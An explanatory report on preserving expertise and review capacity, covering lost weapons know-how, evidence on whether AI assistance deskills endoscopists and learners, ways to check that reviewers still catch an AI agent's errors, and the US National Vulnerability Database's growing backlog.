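Written records can preserve the steps of a procedure, its thresholds and the decisions people made, and good records stay useful for decades. Staff at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of thousands of warheads before it closed, documented every process in detail. *The knowledge issue* (2026), an issue of Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, reports that the laboratory's staff still use those records to make decisions. Fogbank's makers left far less documentation, and more complete records would probably have helped.

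Even careful records tend to omit why someone set a threshold, and people who don't know the reason may keep the threshold too long as well as drop it too soon. GAO describes how NNSA tested another weapon, the B61 bomb, against military requirements from the 1960s, one of which covered conditions that the armed forces no longer used. The requirement was on file, but nobody had checked whether the reason for it still held. Partly to meet it, NNSA tried to develop a new plastic, which added $11 million to the cost, and then abandoned the plastic. The military command responsible took two years to tell NNSA that the requirement was unnecessary and another two to change it.

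Records are also a poor guide to which odd cases matter. A manual can list past exceptions, but an experienced worker sees many small oddities and knows which ones are worth stopping for. Normal conditions are even harder to record, because people seldom describe what never changes. For example, nobody wrote down how much impurity an ordinary batch of Fogbank contained, because nobody had a reason to measure it.

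### Keeping knowledge while people still have it

The cheapest remedy is to record the reasons for decisions. Ron Cosimi, a retired Los Alamos physicist who directed nuclear tests, urges scientists to document what they are doing, how and why. The team designing the W93, the first new American warhead in nearly 30 years, is writing down its decisions as it makes them. Over eight years, the laboratory has also made more than 100 video recordings of its experts, many of them close to retirement. Writing reasons down at the time is likely to work better than recording experts later, because a retiring expert has to remember a choice from long ago and may not mention what always seemed obvious. The laboratory now has an AI tool that searches more than two million documents, but it can only help people find reasons that someone recorded.

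Apprenticeship passes on some of the knowledge that people cannot write down. Los Alamos runs a three-year course in which 10 to 15 staff at a time spend up to 20 hours a week learning weapons science, but one Los Alamos physicist estimates that a weapons designer needs five to ten years to become truly productive. Some skills become unnecessary because engineers build them into equipment. Dennis gives the example of a DNA-copying method that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and now runs on a machine that laboratories buy.

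An apprentice needs someone to learn from, so a replacement has to start before the experienced worker leaves. That was impossible with Fogbank because the old staff had left years before the new team started. Hiring early can make this overlap possible with only a small backlog. At the refund desk, 200 cases arrive each day and six reviewers can handle 216. If one reviewer spends half of each day training her replacement, capacity falls to 198, and after six weeks the desk is about 60 cases behind. If she leaves before the replacement arrives, the desk falls 20 cases further behind every day, and the newcomer has to learn from someone else.

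Periodic practice is the remedy most likely to expose something that nobody knows, provided it resembles the real work. NNSA learned a good deal from its pilot plant runs, but the problem with the final batches surfaced only in 2007. Practice is also easy to cut, as NNSA's was in 2003, because it produces nothing anyone needs that year.

There is little evidence that these methods work. The laboratory estimates that organising its training material saves each new member of the W93 team 55 hours of searching, but it does not report whether people trained this way make better decisions. Recording reasons is still worth doing first, since it costs little and a small team can start at once.

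### An alert that looks too strict

Suppose the refund desk's software sends a case to a reviewer whenever a refund, however small, would go to a payment card the customer added in the past 30 days. The limit used to be three days. The reviewer who raised it had seen thieves break into accounts, add their own cards, wait two or three weeks and request several small refunds. The settings file contains the new limit, the date and her name, but not why she raised it.

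After she leaves, her successor sees that this alert produces 40 of the desk's 200 daily cases and that reviewers have rejected almost none of them in six months. He sets the alert back to three days. If the cards' ages are spread evenly, this removes 36 of the 40 cases, which is one reviewer's daily work. The five remaining reviewers can now keep up, so the change looks like good management.

The low rejection rate misled him, because it could mean either that the alert was useless or that it had worked and thieves had given up trying. The agent now pays those small refunds without review, and the company may learn of the fraud only when customers complain weeks later. Removing a rule that seems to catch nothing is one of the steps in Carlucci and colleagues' account of drift, and it is much easier to do when the person who knew the reason for the rule has left.

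A short note beside the setting could have prevented this by describing the original fraud, explaining why the limit is 30 days and stating what would make it safe to relax the limit, such as a new check with the bank on who owns each card. Without that last part, the desk could end up like the B61 programme, working to a requirement that no longer served its purpose.

The desk can also recreate the old fraud as a planted error, using a test account with a three-week-old card and three small refund requests. If someone relaxes the alert, the test case never reaches a reviewer, and the desk finds out within a day. New reviewers can practise on the same case and learn what the thieves' requests looked like.

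## Colonoscopy with AI: do specialists lose skill?

Fogbank's makers took their skill with them when they retired, but automation can also erode the skill of people who stay in their jobs. Lisanne Bainbridge analyzed this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) for factory control rooms and cockpits, where a person watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

Physical skills fade with disuse, so an operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may control it no better than a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people best recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. But the operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that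 later operators would never acquire those skills.

Watching the machine is no easier. In experiments Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people could not keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She also warned against graceful degradation in the machine itself, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides it until nobody can correct it. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

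Her argument was mostly about mechanism, and for a long time nobody tested it on medical AI with an outcome that matters to patients. Colonoscopy made such a test possible. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A clinic that sometimes switches the tool off can use the detection rate to measure how well its doctors do without it.

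### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the tool was automatically on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the tool.

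The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years in practice. Before they had the AI tool, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The detection rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

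The most serious objection is that the two groups were made up of different patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. However, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, and the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases.

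The detection rate with the AI switched on adds to this suspicion. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, lower than their rate before they had any AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same tool raised detection by about a fifth. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both fall. Lost skill could also explain the low rate, if the doctors searched less carefully even with the AI on, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

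The researchers also lacked data on withdrawal time, which is how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that withdrawal time could have had a large effect on detection. Without it, a manager cannot tell from the figures whether a doctor has lost skill and needs practice, or has started to hurry and needs a shorter list of patients.

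Another criticism is that the secondary outcomes did not significantly decline, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but it missed statistical significance (p = 0.071) because the count varies so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

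The Polish figures are therefore good evidence that detection fell, but weak evidence that AI caused the fall. The researchers said much the same in a published reply to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) and other letters, describing their study as a way to generate hypotheses and asking for proper trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, looked for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found it only in this study.

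### Three years in Yokohama

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found a different result over a much longer period at a single Japanese hospital. The hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched each patient examined with AI to one examined without it who was similar in age, sex, bowel preparation and reason for the examination.

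| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no beginners |
| Period after AI arrived | About three months | Three years |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 2,356 after matching |
| Share of work done without AI after it arrived | 47% | About half |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline over time |

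*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference, reports overall adenoma detection rates from the same study of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without. To look for a trend, the team kept a running score of each group's results without AI, in blocks of 50 colonoscopies, and compared it with limits for acceptable performance. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived got better at working without it, while those who had started below 25% stayed about the same.

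The journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that developers of the AI system were on the study team. Another problem with the design is that every doctor used the AI, so nobody knows how much the good detectors would have improved over three years without it. A larger gain from experience could have hidden a small loss of skill.

The doctors had found significantly more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised the possibility that the AI was distracting them with trivial growths. If so, a clinic's adenoma detection rate could rise while the clinic became worse at preventing cancer.

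In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Yokohama team confirmed that the figures for invasive cancers were 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, and those for high-grade adenomas were 4.6% and 3.0%. The raw counts in the reply suggest that these are percentages of the growths found, not of the patients. The 79 high-grade adenomas found without AI are 4.6% of about 1,700, and the 72 found with AI are 3.0% of about 2,400. AI finds many small growths, which lowers the serious share even when the number of serious growths barely changes. Each group had 2,356 patients, so the number of high-grade adenomas per patient was nearly the same with and without AI.

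The difference in cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The team replied that these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, large enough for a doctor to see without AI, so the patients in the two kinds of room had probably differed in some unmeasured way. This is plausible, but it is an awkward defence because such differences could have affected the main result too.

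Neither study settles the question, and the Polish one should not be quoted alone. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found no change in unaided skill.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Random assignment avoids the problem of changing patients. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant and a control group worked without one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The group that had been given the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group.

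That gap was probably too large. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and weak participants with the AI could meet this requirement by copying its answers. A second experiment screened people with a test beforehand instead. The AI group then scored 71% against the control group's 77%, a smaller gap but still statistically significant. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%. Those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference between these two groups may partly reflect existing differences between the people in them.

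Participants were also more likely to skip problems after losing the AI. The effect was clear in the first experiment and less clear in the second. Nobody lost money by skipping or answering wrongly. Some of the measured loss may therefore be a loss of patience, which could matter less in a job where mistakes have consequences.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues found no such harm in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, with or without AI, then asked everyone follow-up questions to answer without it. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better. But the follow-up questions were about the same problem, so they tested what people had understood and remembered. Liu and colleagues set new problems, which is closer to what a reviewer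 faces when the AI fails.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, help explain why results differ. They gave 124 people logic puzzles and charged some of them more than others for each hint. People asked for hints more often when they were cheap. Everyone became faster at the puzzles, but those with cheap hints improved less than those with none, though the evidence for this was weak. In the researchers' statistical model, the share of time a person spent thinking before asking for a hint predicted how much they improved, but the number of hints didn't.

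People may also be poor judges of their own decline. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had just worked with AI did not reliably do better without it than people who had never had it, but they rated their unaided success higher. Among 97 participants, those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. A manager may therefore misjudge whether reviewers could still manage without AI by asking them or by looking at their results with it.

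These experiments lasted minutes or an hour, and most participants were learning an unfamiliar puzzle or brushing up on school arithmetic. Failing to learn a skill is different from losing it after 28 years of practice, so the results apply more directly to a new reviewer who has worked with an AI agent since her first day than to an experienced colleague.

### Compared with never having had AI

Much of the disagreement comes from studies that compare different things. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give a precise definition of what a deskilling study should measure, which they call the skilling effect. For a given time *t*, it is the average over all the people in the study of

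(result at *t* without AI, after using AI until then) − (result at *t*, having never used AI).

A negative number means deskilling, and a positive one means people have learned from working with AI. The second term is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a history of using AI. In a trial, researchers have to estimate it from other people, chosen at random, who never get the tool.

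Suppose a company's refund reviewers caught 90 of every 100 bad refunds unaided before it introduced an AI agent, and now catch 70 unaided. But fraud has also become harder to spot, and reviewers at a similar desk that never had the agent have gone from 90 to 80. The skilling effect is then −10 points, half the drop in the company's own records. Budzyń and colleagues had only the before-and-after comparison, and Okumura and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Liu and colleagues did measure a skilling effect, of about −6 points in their second experiment, but only over about 15 minutes.

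Wang and Baiocchi distinguish this from the habituation effect, which is the difference between people who have used AI for a long time and people using it for the first time, when both groups have it. A reviewer might become better at working with an agent and worse at working alone, or the reverse. To measure both effects, they propose a trial in which some people always have AI, some never do, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. Such a trial needs far more people than one refund desk employs. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 addressed changes in people's behaviour over time at all.

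### A model of forgetting

With so little long-term data, some researchers have turned to mathematics. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, start from three assumptions: people need some existing ability in order to learn, they learn by practising, and they forget what they don't use. Their equation for the change in a person's ability *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

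*D* is the share of work the person hands to AI. The first term is learning, at speed *α*, and it shrinks as *D* grows because the person practices less. The second term is forgetting, at speed *β*. The small number *ε* lets someone with no ability left start learning again, very slowly. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate.

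In simulations, people's ability collapses once the AI reaches about 85% of the maximum capability in the model. Requiring people to do 20% of their work without AI raises their final ability by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, but they still lose most of their ability. Even with 40% unaided work, it reaches only 0.528.

How much practice is enough depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. If *D* stays fixed and *ε* is small enough to ignore, ability settles where learning and forgetting balance:

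*H* ≈ 1 − (*β*/*α*) × *D*/(1 − *D*).

With 20% unaided practice, *D*/(1 − *D*) is 4. People then keep about 80% of their ability if they forget one-twentieth as fast as they learn, but little more than 20% if they forget one-fifth as fast. The same 20% rule could therefore work well in one job and fail in another.

For medicine, Park and colleagues took a forgetting rate of 2% a week from the Polish study, treating the whole disputed drop as lost skill. At that rate, a doctor who used AI for every colonoscopy would lose almost two-thirds of her ability in a year. Park and colleagues acknowledge that existing evidence doesn't test the collapse itself and that the threshold is a hypothesis. The model is useful for showing what a trial would need to measure, but it isn't a sound basis for a manager to set a practice quota.

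Forgetting also varies with the kind of skill. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that automation left pilots' manual flying largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose faults and decide what to do next. They also report that calculators improved students' mathematical skills across dozens of classroom studies. Reviewing refunds is more like a pilot's diagnosis than like arithmetic, so the pilot findings are a reason for concern, though only by analogy.

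### Catching the AI's mistakes

Nearly all of this research measures how well people work after the AI is taken away. But a reviewer who oversees an AI agent usually has the agent's proposal in front of her, and her job is to notice when the agent is wrong.

These skills overlap, because she can hardly recognise a bad refund if she no longer knows what a good one looks like. Bainbridge made the same point about operators, who need to know how a process should behave to tell when it is going wrong. But a reviewer can have one skill without the other. Someone who judges refunds well unaided may still defer to a confident recommendation, a tendency called automation bias. Someone else may have become slow at working out refunds from scratch but know which mistakes this agent tends to make.

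Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might stop scanning every frame for polyps and take more care to expose the folds that can hide them. The researchers consider skill reallocation harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills people need when the AI is missing or misleading. They want hospitals to audit performance separately with and without AI.

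Even those two figures are not enough for oversight. Suppose the refund agent is right in 190 of 200 escalated cases and wrong in ten. A reviewer who catches eight of the ten errors and never rejects a good refund is right 99% of the time. If she later catches only four, she is catching half as many errors as before but is still right 97% of the time. Detecting this decline requires measuring her accuracy only on cases where the agent was wrong, and planting errors is a way to supply such cases.

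Some early evidence suggests that AI changes how people look for problems while it is running. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Such lapses may come from trust in the tool or, where people approve one request after another, from fatigue. Practising without the AI wouldn't necessarily reduce either.

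Bainbridge also objected to planted errors. She thought it would be a mistake to increase a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Adding two planted errors a day to the ten real ones would make the refund agent look slightly worse than it is. The desk can limit the damage by telling reviewers that it plants errors and by identifying each one after the decision.

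### Does scheduled practice help?

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand "for a short period in each shift", or training them on simulators if that was impossible. Van de Sande and colleagues propose the same for medicine, with periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. Aviation regulators recommend manual flying for similar reasons, and some licence rules require recent practice.

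The idea is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it. None of these studies randomly assigned experienced workers to scheduled practice or to none and then compared their skills. The support comes from the puzzle experiment, where time spent thinking alone was correlated with improvement, from the hint-takers in the fractions experiment, and from simulations that assume practice works.

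After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it, far more unaided practice than any quota is likely to require. Either they lost skill within three months despite that practice, or something other than lost skill probably caused much of the drop in their performance. Both possibilities complicate using the Polish study to argue for scheduled practice. The doctors in Yokohama did about the same share of their colonoscopies unaided and showed no decline, so the amount of practice cannot explain the different results.

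Feedback may matter as much as the amount of practice. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so she can keep making the same mistake without learning from it. Bainbridge thought that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. In the fractions and puzzle experiments, participants saw the correct answers, and those who worked alone improved or maintained their performance. Practicing without AI and then seeing the right answer is therefore probably better than just switching the AI off, although nobody has compared the two directly.

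Practising without the AI also means worse care for real patients if the AI helps them. In Yokohama, doctors found adenomas in about eight fewer patients per hundred without it. A refund desk can avoid most of this harm. Reviewers can decide a case from the customer's message and the account record before they see the agent's proposal, and a colleague can look at the cases where their decision differs from the proposal. Reviewers can also practise on old cases whose outcome the company already knows, which gives them reliable feedback and puts no customer at risk.

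Unaided reviews still take extra time. Suppose each takes 15 minutes instead of ten. Six reviewers handling 200 cases a day have 160 spare minutes between them, enough to review 32 of the cases unaided, or about five each. If one reviewer leaves, the spare time disappears. The remaining five could handle 180 cases a day if all their reviews were aided, but only 164 if they kept doing 32 unaided.

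## The US vulnerability database: a review backlog that kept growing

The refund desk falls behind by 20 cases a day when one reviewer leaves. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government database of security flaws in software and hardware, lost nearly all of its reviewers at once in February 2024. It still had a backlog two years later, when the agency in charge stopped trying to review everything. The NVD is an expert review queue facing rising demand, and government auditors have published unusually detailed figures about it. It is not a case of AI oversight, because its reviewers examine reports of flaws rather than the decisions of an AI system.

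Someone who finds a flaw reports it to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which gives it an identifier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, automatically copies each new record within about an hour. Analysts then add a severity score, the type of weakness, references and a machine-readable list of the affected products and versions. NIST calls this work enrichment. The product list takes the most time, and security software relies on it to match new flaws with the programs a company runs.

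### A contract that ran out

The Office of Inspector General at the U.S. Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, examined the backlog in *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Nearly all the analysts worked for one contractor. A larger company bought that firm in January 2021, so the contractor was no longer eligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement before February 2024. They did not sign a new contract until May 2024, three months after enrichment had almost stopped, and did not have a fully trained team until November.

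The database also lost about half of its funding when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had paid nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, paid nothing the next year. The auditors wrote that the NIST division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more money. NIST's lawyers replied that the division had asked, and that NIST had found one-off sums of about $2.3 million in fiscal 2024 and $2 million in 2025, although its laboratory budget had shrunk by about $20 million. Both accounts could be true if the division asked late, because the extra money arrived more than a month after the work had stopped.

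With the new contract signed, NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. About 13,000 flaws were awaiting review at the start of June, so NIST had to review 3,250 of them a month on top of new arrivals. The auditors put the total at roughly 6,200 a month. Through the end of 2025, NIST never completed more than 5,000 reviews in any month.

The auditors estimated that analysts could have enriched about 5,300 flaws a month if all of them had been fully trained and had done nothing else. At that rate, if new flaws had arrived at a steady pace, NIST would have cleared the backlog in mid-November, about six weeks late. But the analysts were still learning, and some also answered users' emails or worked on another programme. That summer they enriched fewer flaws than arrived, and by the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

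### How a queue grows

The size of any backlog follows from simple bookkeeping:

backlog tomorrow = backlog today + arrivals − completions.

The database's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to NIST (2026). But *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a count of 48,150 new flaws published by the CVE Program that year, so the backlog still grew by about 6,000.

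When a team can handle more cases than arrive, the backlog doesn't grow indefinitely, but cases still have to wait. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time a case spends in the system, including the review itself, is

time = 1/(capacity − arrivals).

Multiplying this time by the arrival rate gives the average number of cases in the system. For a team that can review 100 cases a day:

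| Arrivals per day | Average time in the system | Average number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

An increase from 95 arrivals to 99 adds only 4% to the work, but the time from arrival to finished review becomes five times as long. Reviewers cannot use idle time from a quiet day on a busy one, and a team near full load has little spare time to catch up.

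Suppose the team loses a tenth of its capacity and can review only 90 cases a day. With 80 arrivals a day, the average time doubles to 0.1 days, which few people would notice. With 95, the backlog grows by five cases a day without limit, and the formula no longer applies. Before the loss, the average time was 0.05 days with 80 arrivals and 0.2 days with 95, and a manager would probably have been happy with either. The manager would have seen the risk much more clearly by looking at arrivals as a share of capacity, which was 80% or 95%.

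In the model, the whole team works like a single reviewer who takes cases in order. Cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, and review times follow an exponential distribution, so most reviews are short and a few are very long. Nobody withdraws a case, and the queue has had time to settle. The formula for several reviewers is more complicated, but waiting times still rise steeply near full load.

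Real arrivals are less regular than the model assumes. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that 43% of flaws in early 2026 came out on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, and that 619 came out on one day in March. This bunching makes waits longer than the formula predicts, and sudden simultaneous demand, such as Waymo's driverless cars created during a San Francisco blackout, makes them longer still. The model also treats capacity as fixed, but reviewers under pressure may work faster and check less.

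### The cost of a slow replacement

A new contract did not immediately add capacity at NIST, because its analysts need several months of training. The same delay would affect the refund desk, with its 200 cases a day. Suppose one of the six reviewers leaves, and the company takes 60 working days to hire a replacement and another 60 to train her. During training she does half the normal work, but a colleague spends half of each day teaching her, so the desk gains no capacity. It falls 20 cases behind on each of the 120 days and builds a backlog of 2,400.

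Once she is trained, the desk has room for only 16 extra cases a day, so it needs another 150 working days to catch up. A single resignation has disrupted the queue for more than a year. In general,

time to clear = (daily shortfall × length of the delay)/(spare daily capacity afterwards).

If arrivals rise by 8% in the meantime, to 216 a day, the desk has no spare capacity and never catches up. Something similar happened at NIST, where the trained team worked faster than any before it but still received more reports of flaws than it could handle.

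NIST could have shortened the delay by using its 19 months of warning to train a new team before the old contract ended. It could also have used work from CISA, which began publishing its own enrichment in May 2024 and at first covered nearly all the same tasks. NIST did not want CISA's work to look like its own, but its software could not show who had supplied each piece of data until NIST finished changing the system in March 2025. Meanwhile the two agencies, which used the same contractor, duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. A refund desk that expects to borrow reviewers from the fraud department should set up their accounts and permissions before it needs their help.

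### Exploited flaws that waited

Attackers never use most published flaws. CISA keeps a catalogue of those they are known to have used, and federal agencies must fix these within two weeks. NIST officials said they prioritise these flaws. The Office of Inspector General tested this on 226 flaws that CISA added to the catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025 and that NIST had not yet analysed. Enrichment was late for 34% of them.

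The auditors counted a flaw as "late" if it took more than one weekday, a standard they chose because NIST had never defined one. The standard is strict, but 226 flaws in 23 months is only about ten a month, when NIST was completing thousands. Some of the late ones may date from the months when work had almost stopped. Otherwise, a shortage of analysts doesn't explain the delays well, because ten urgent cases a month would have taken little of their time. Analysts had a rule about which cases to do first but no deadline.

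In April 2026 NIST stated that its backlog contained no flaws from CISA's catalogue. This is consistent with the auditors' finding, because a flaw that waits a week for enrichment leaves the backlog once it is enriched. An AI review team should record how long each urgent case took as well as how many are still waiting, because the count leaves out delays that have already ended.

### How much of the surge came from AI?

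NIST's lawyers complained that the auditors had ignored the growth of AI, which coincided with the contract lapse and a rapid rise in reported flaws. AI-found flaws are a weak explanation for the original backlog. Gamblin estimated that even between January and April 2026 they made up less than 1% of the total. The growth in records during those months came mainly from cataloguing. GitHub, which hosts software code, published 4,313 records, up from 785 a year earlier, largely by giving CVE identifiers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. Records from the security company VulnCheck rose from 26 to 837. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, more organisations are also now allowed to issue identifiers.

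New flaws averaged about 5,000 a month from January to April. By 14 November, the lower of two counts that Cornelißen cites had reached 97,664 for the year, or about 12,000 a month since April. The higher count, VulnCheck's, had already passed 100,000. The increase followed Anthropic's introduction in April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

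Nobody has directly measured AI's share of this increase. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority" of what the company sees. VulnCheck could credit only 442 flaws to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, but many other researchers and companies also search code with AI. AI is probably the main cause of the growth since the spring, but it cannot explain the backlog of 27,000 flaws that NIST already had in December 2025.

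The surge also shows how hard it is to plan capacity from a forecast. In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, predicted 59,427 new flaws for the year, with a 90% range from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). The November total fell inside that range, but the range was too wide to be much help in deciding how many analysts to hire. A trigger based on the number of flaws actually coming in would have been more useful.

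### What NIST dropped in April 2026

On 15 April 2026, NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a security conference in Arizona that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST published new rules on its website the same day, effective immediately.

Analysts now prioritize flaws listed in CISA's catalogue and flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses. Critical software under a 2021 executive order includes operating systems, web browsers and security tools, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*. NIST still publishes all other flaws but labels them "Not Scheduled". Analysts no longer routinely add their own severity score when the submitter has supplied one, and they re-examine an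 edited record only if they know the change matters.

NIST gave the same "Not Scheduled" label to the whole backlog from before 1 March. It said it might enrich some of those entries later, as resources allowed. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular entry.

Triage, or sorting cases by urgency, changes which cases wait but does not add capacity. Suppose the team that can review 90 cases a day receives 95, of which 40 are urgent, and reviewers always take urgent cases first, even if that means interrupting another review. Under the same assumptions as before, an urgent case then spends an average of 1/(90 − 40) = 0.02 days in the system. The backlog still grows by five cases a day, and nearly all of it is routine work. To stop the growth, the team has to refuse some cases, which is called load shedding. NIST did both by prioritizing some flaws and no longer promising to review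 the rest.

With 12,000 flaws arriving each month and capacity to review 5,000, the new rules will keep the queue stable only if less than about 42% of flaws qualify for priority. Keeping the analysts at 80% of capacity, to leave some slack, would lower that limit to a third. When the rules began, outsiders could not easily check how many flaws would qualify. In May, Jericho (2026) complained in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* that NIST had not released an exact list of the products it would cover.

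Jericho, who works on a rival vulnerability database, also tracked the official dashboard. The large number of flaws under "Awaiting Analysis" disappeared overnight when NIST changed its categories. The number marked "Not Scheduled" then fell from 123,755 on 15 April to 46,788 on 7 May, which Jericho called a shell game. The fall may have an innocent explanation, since NIST had announced that it would move flaws it had deferred the year before into another category in batches, and most of the fall came in four drops of just under 20,000. But anyone who relied on the dashboard to judge NIST's progress could have mistaken relabelling for completed work. Publishing the old and new categories side by side for a few months would have prevented this.

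### Who does the work instead?

Dropping duplicate severity scores probably does users little harm. By August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations that submit flaws included a score, and CISA supplied most of the missing scores. NIST's lawyers objected that the law requires NIST to rate flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can use and modify. The auditors replied that the law does not require NIST to calculate a score for every flaw. NIST officials also worried that companies might understate the severity of their own flaws, but gave the auditors no evidence of this.

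Missing product lists are a bigger problem. CISA stopped making them in December 2024, partly because they took so long, which left NIST as the only government source. Without a product list, a company's security software may not recognise that a flaw affects a program the company runs. Each user must then work this out or pay a commercial service to do it, so many organisations may repeat work that one analyst could have done for all. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors in 2026 to fix flaws that Mythos had found. A small company can't do that. It can email NIST, but only if it already knows about the flaw and suspects that it matters.

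How much harm this does depends on how many neglected flaws turn out to be dangerous. Gamblin expected fewer than 1% of the records from GitHub and VulnCheck to need urgent action. The security group Cisco Talos found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue had risen 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). VulnCheck's figures are less consistent. It found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had barely changed since 2024, as The Next Web reports, but it also puts the exploited share of all flaws at a steady 1.4%. If the total has doubled, a steady share would mean twice as many exploited flaws.

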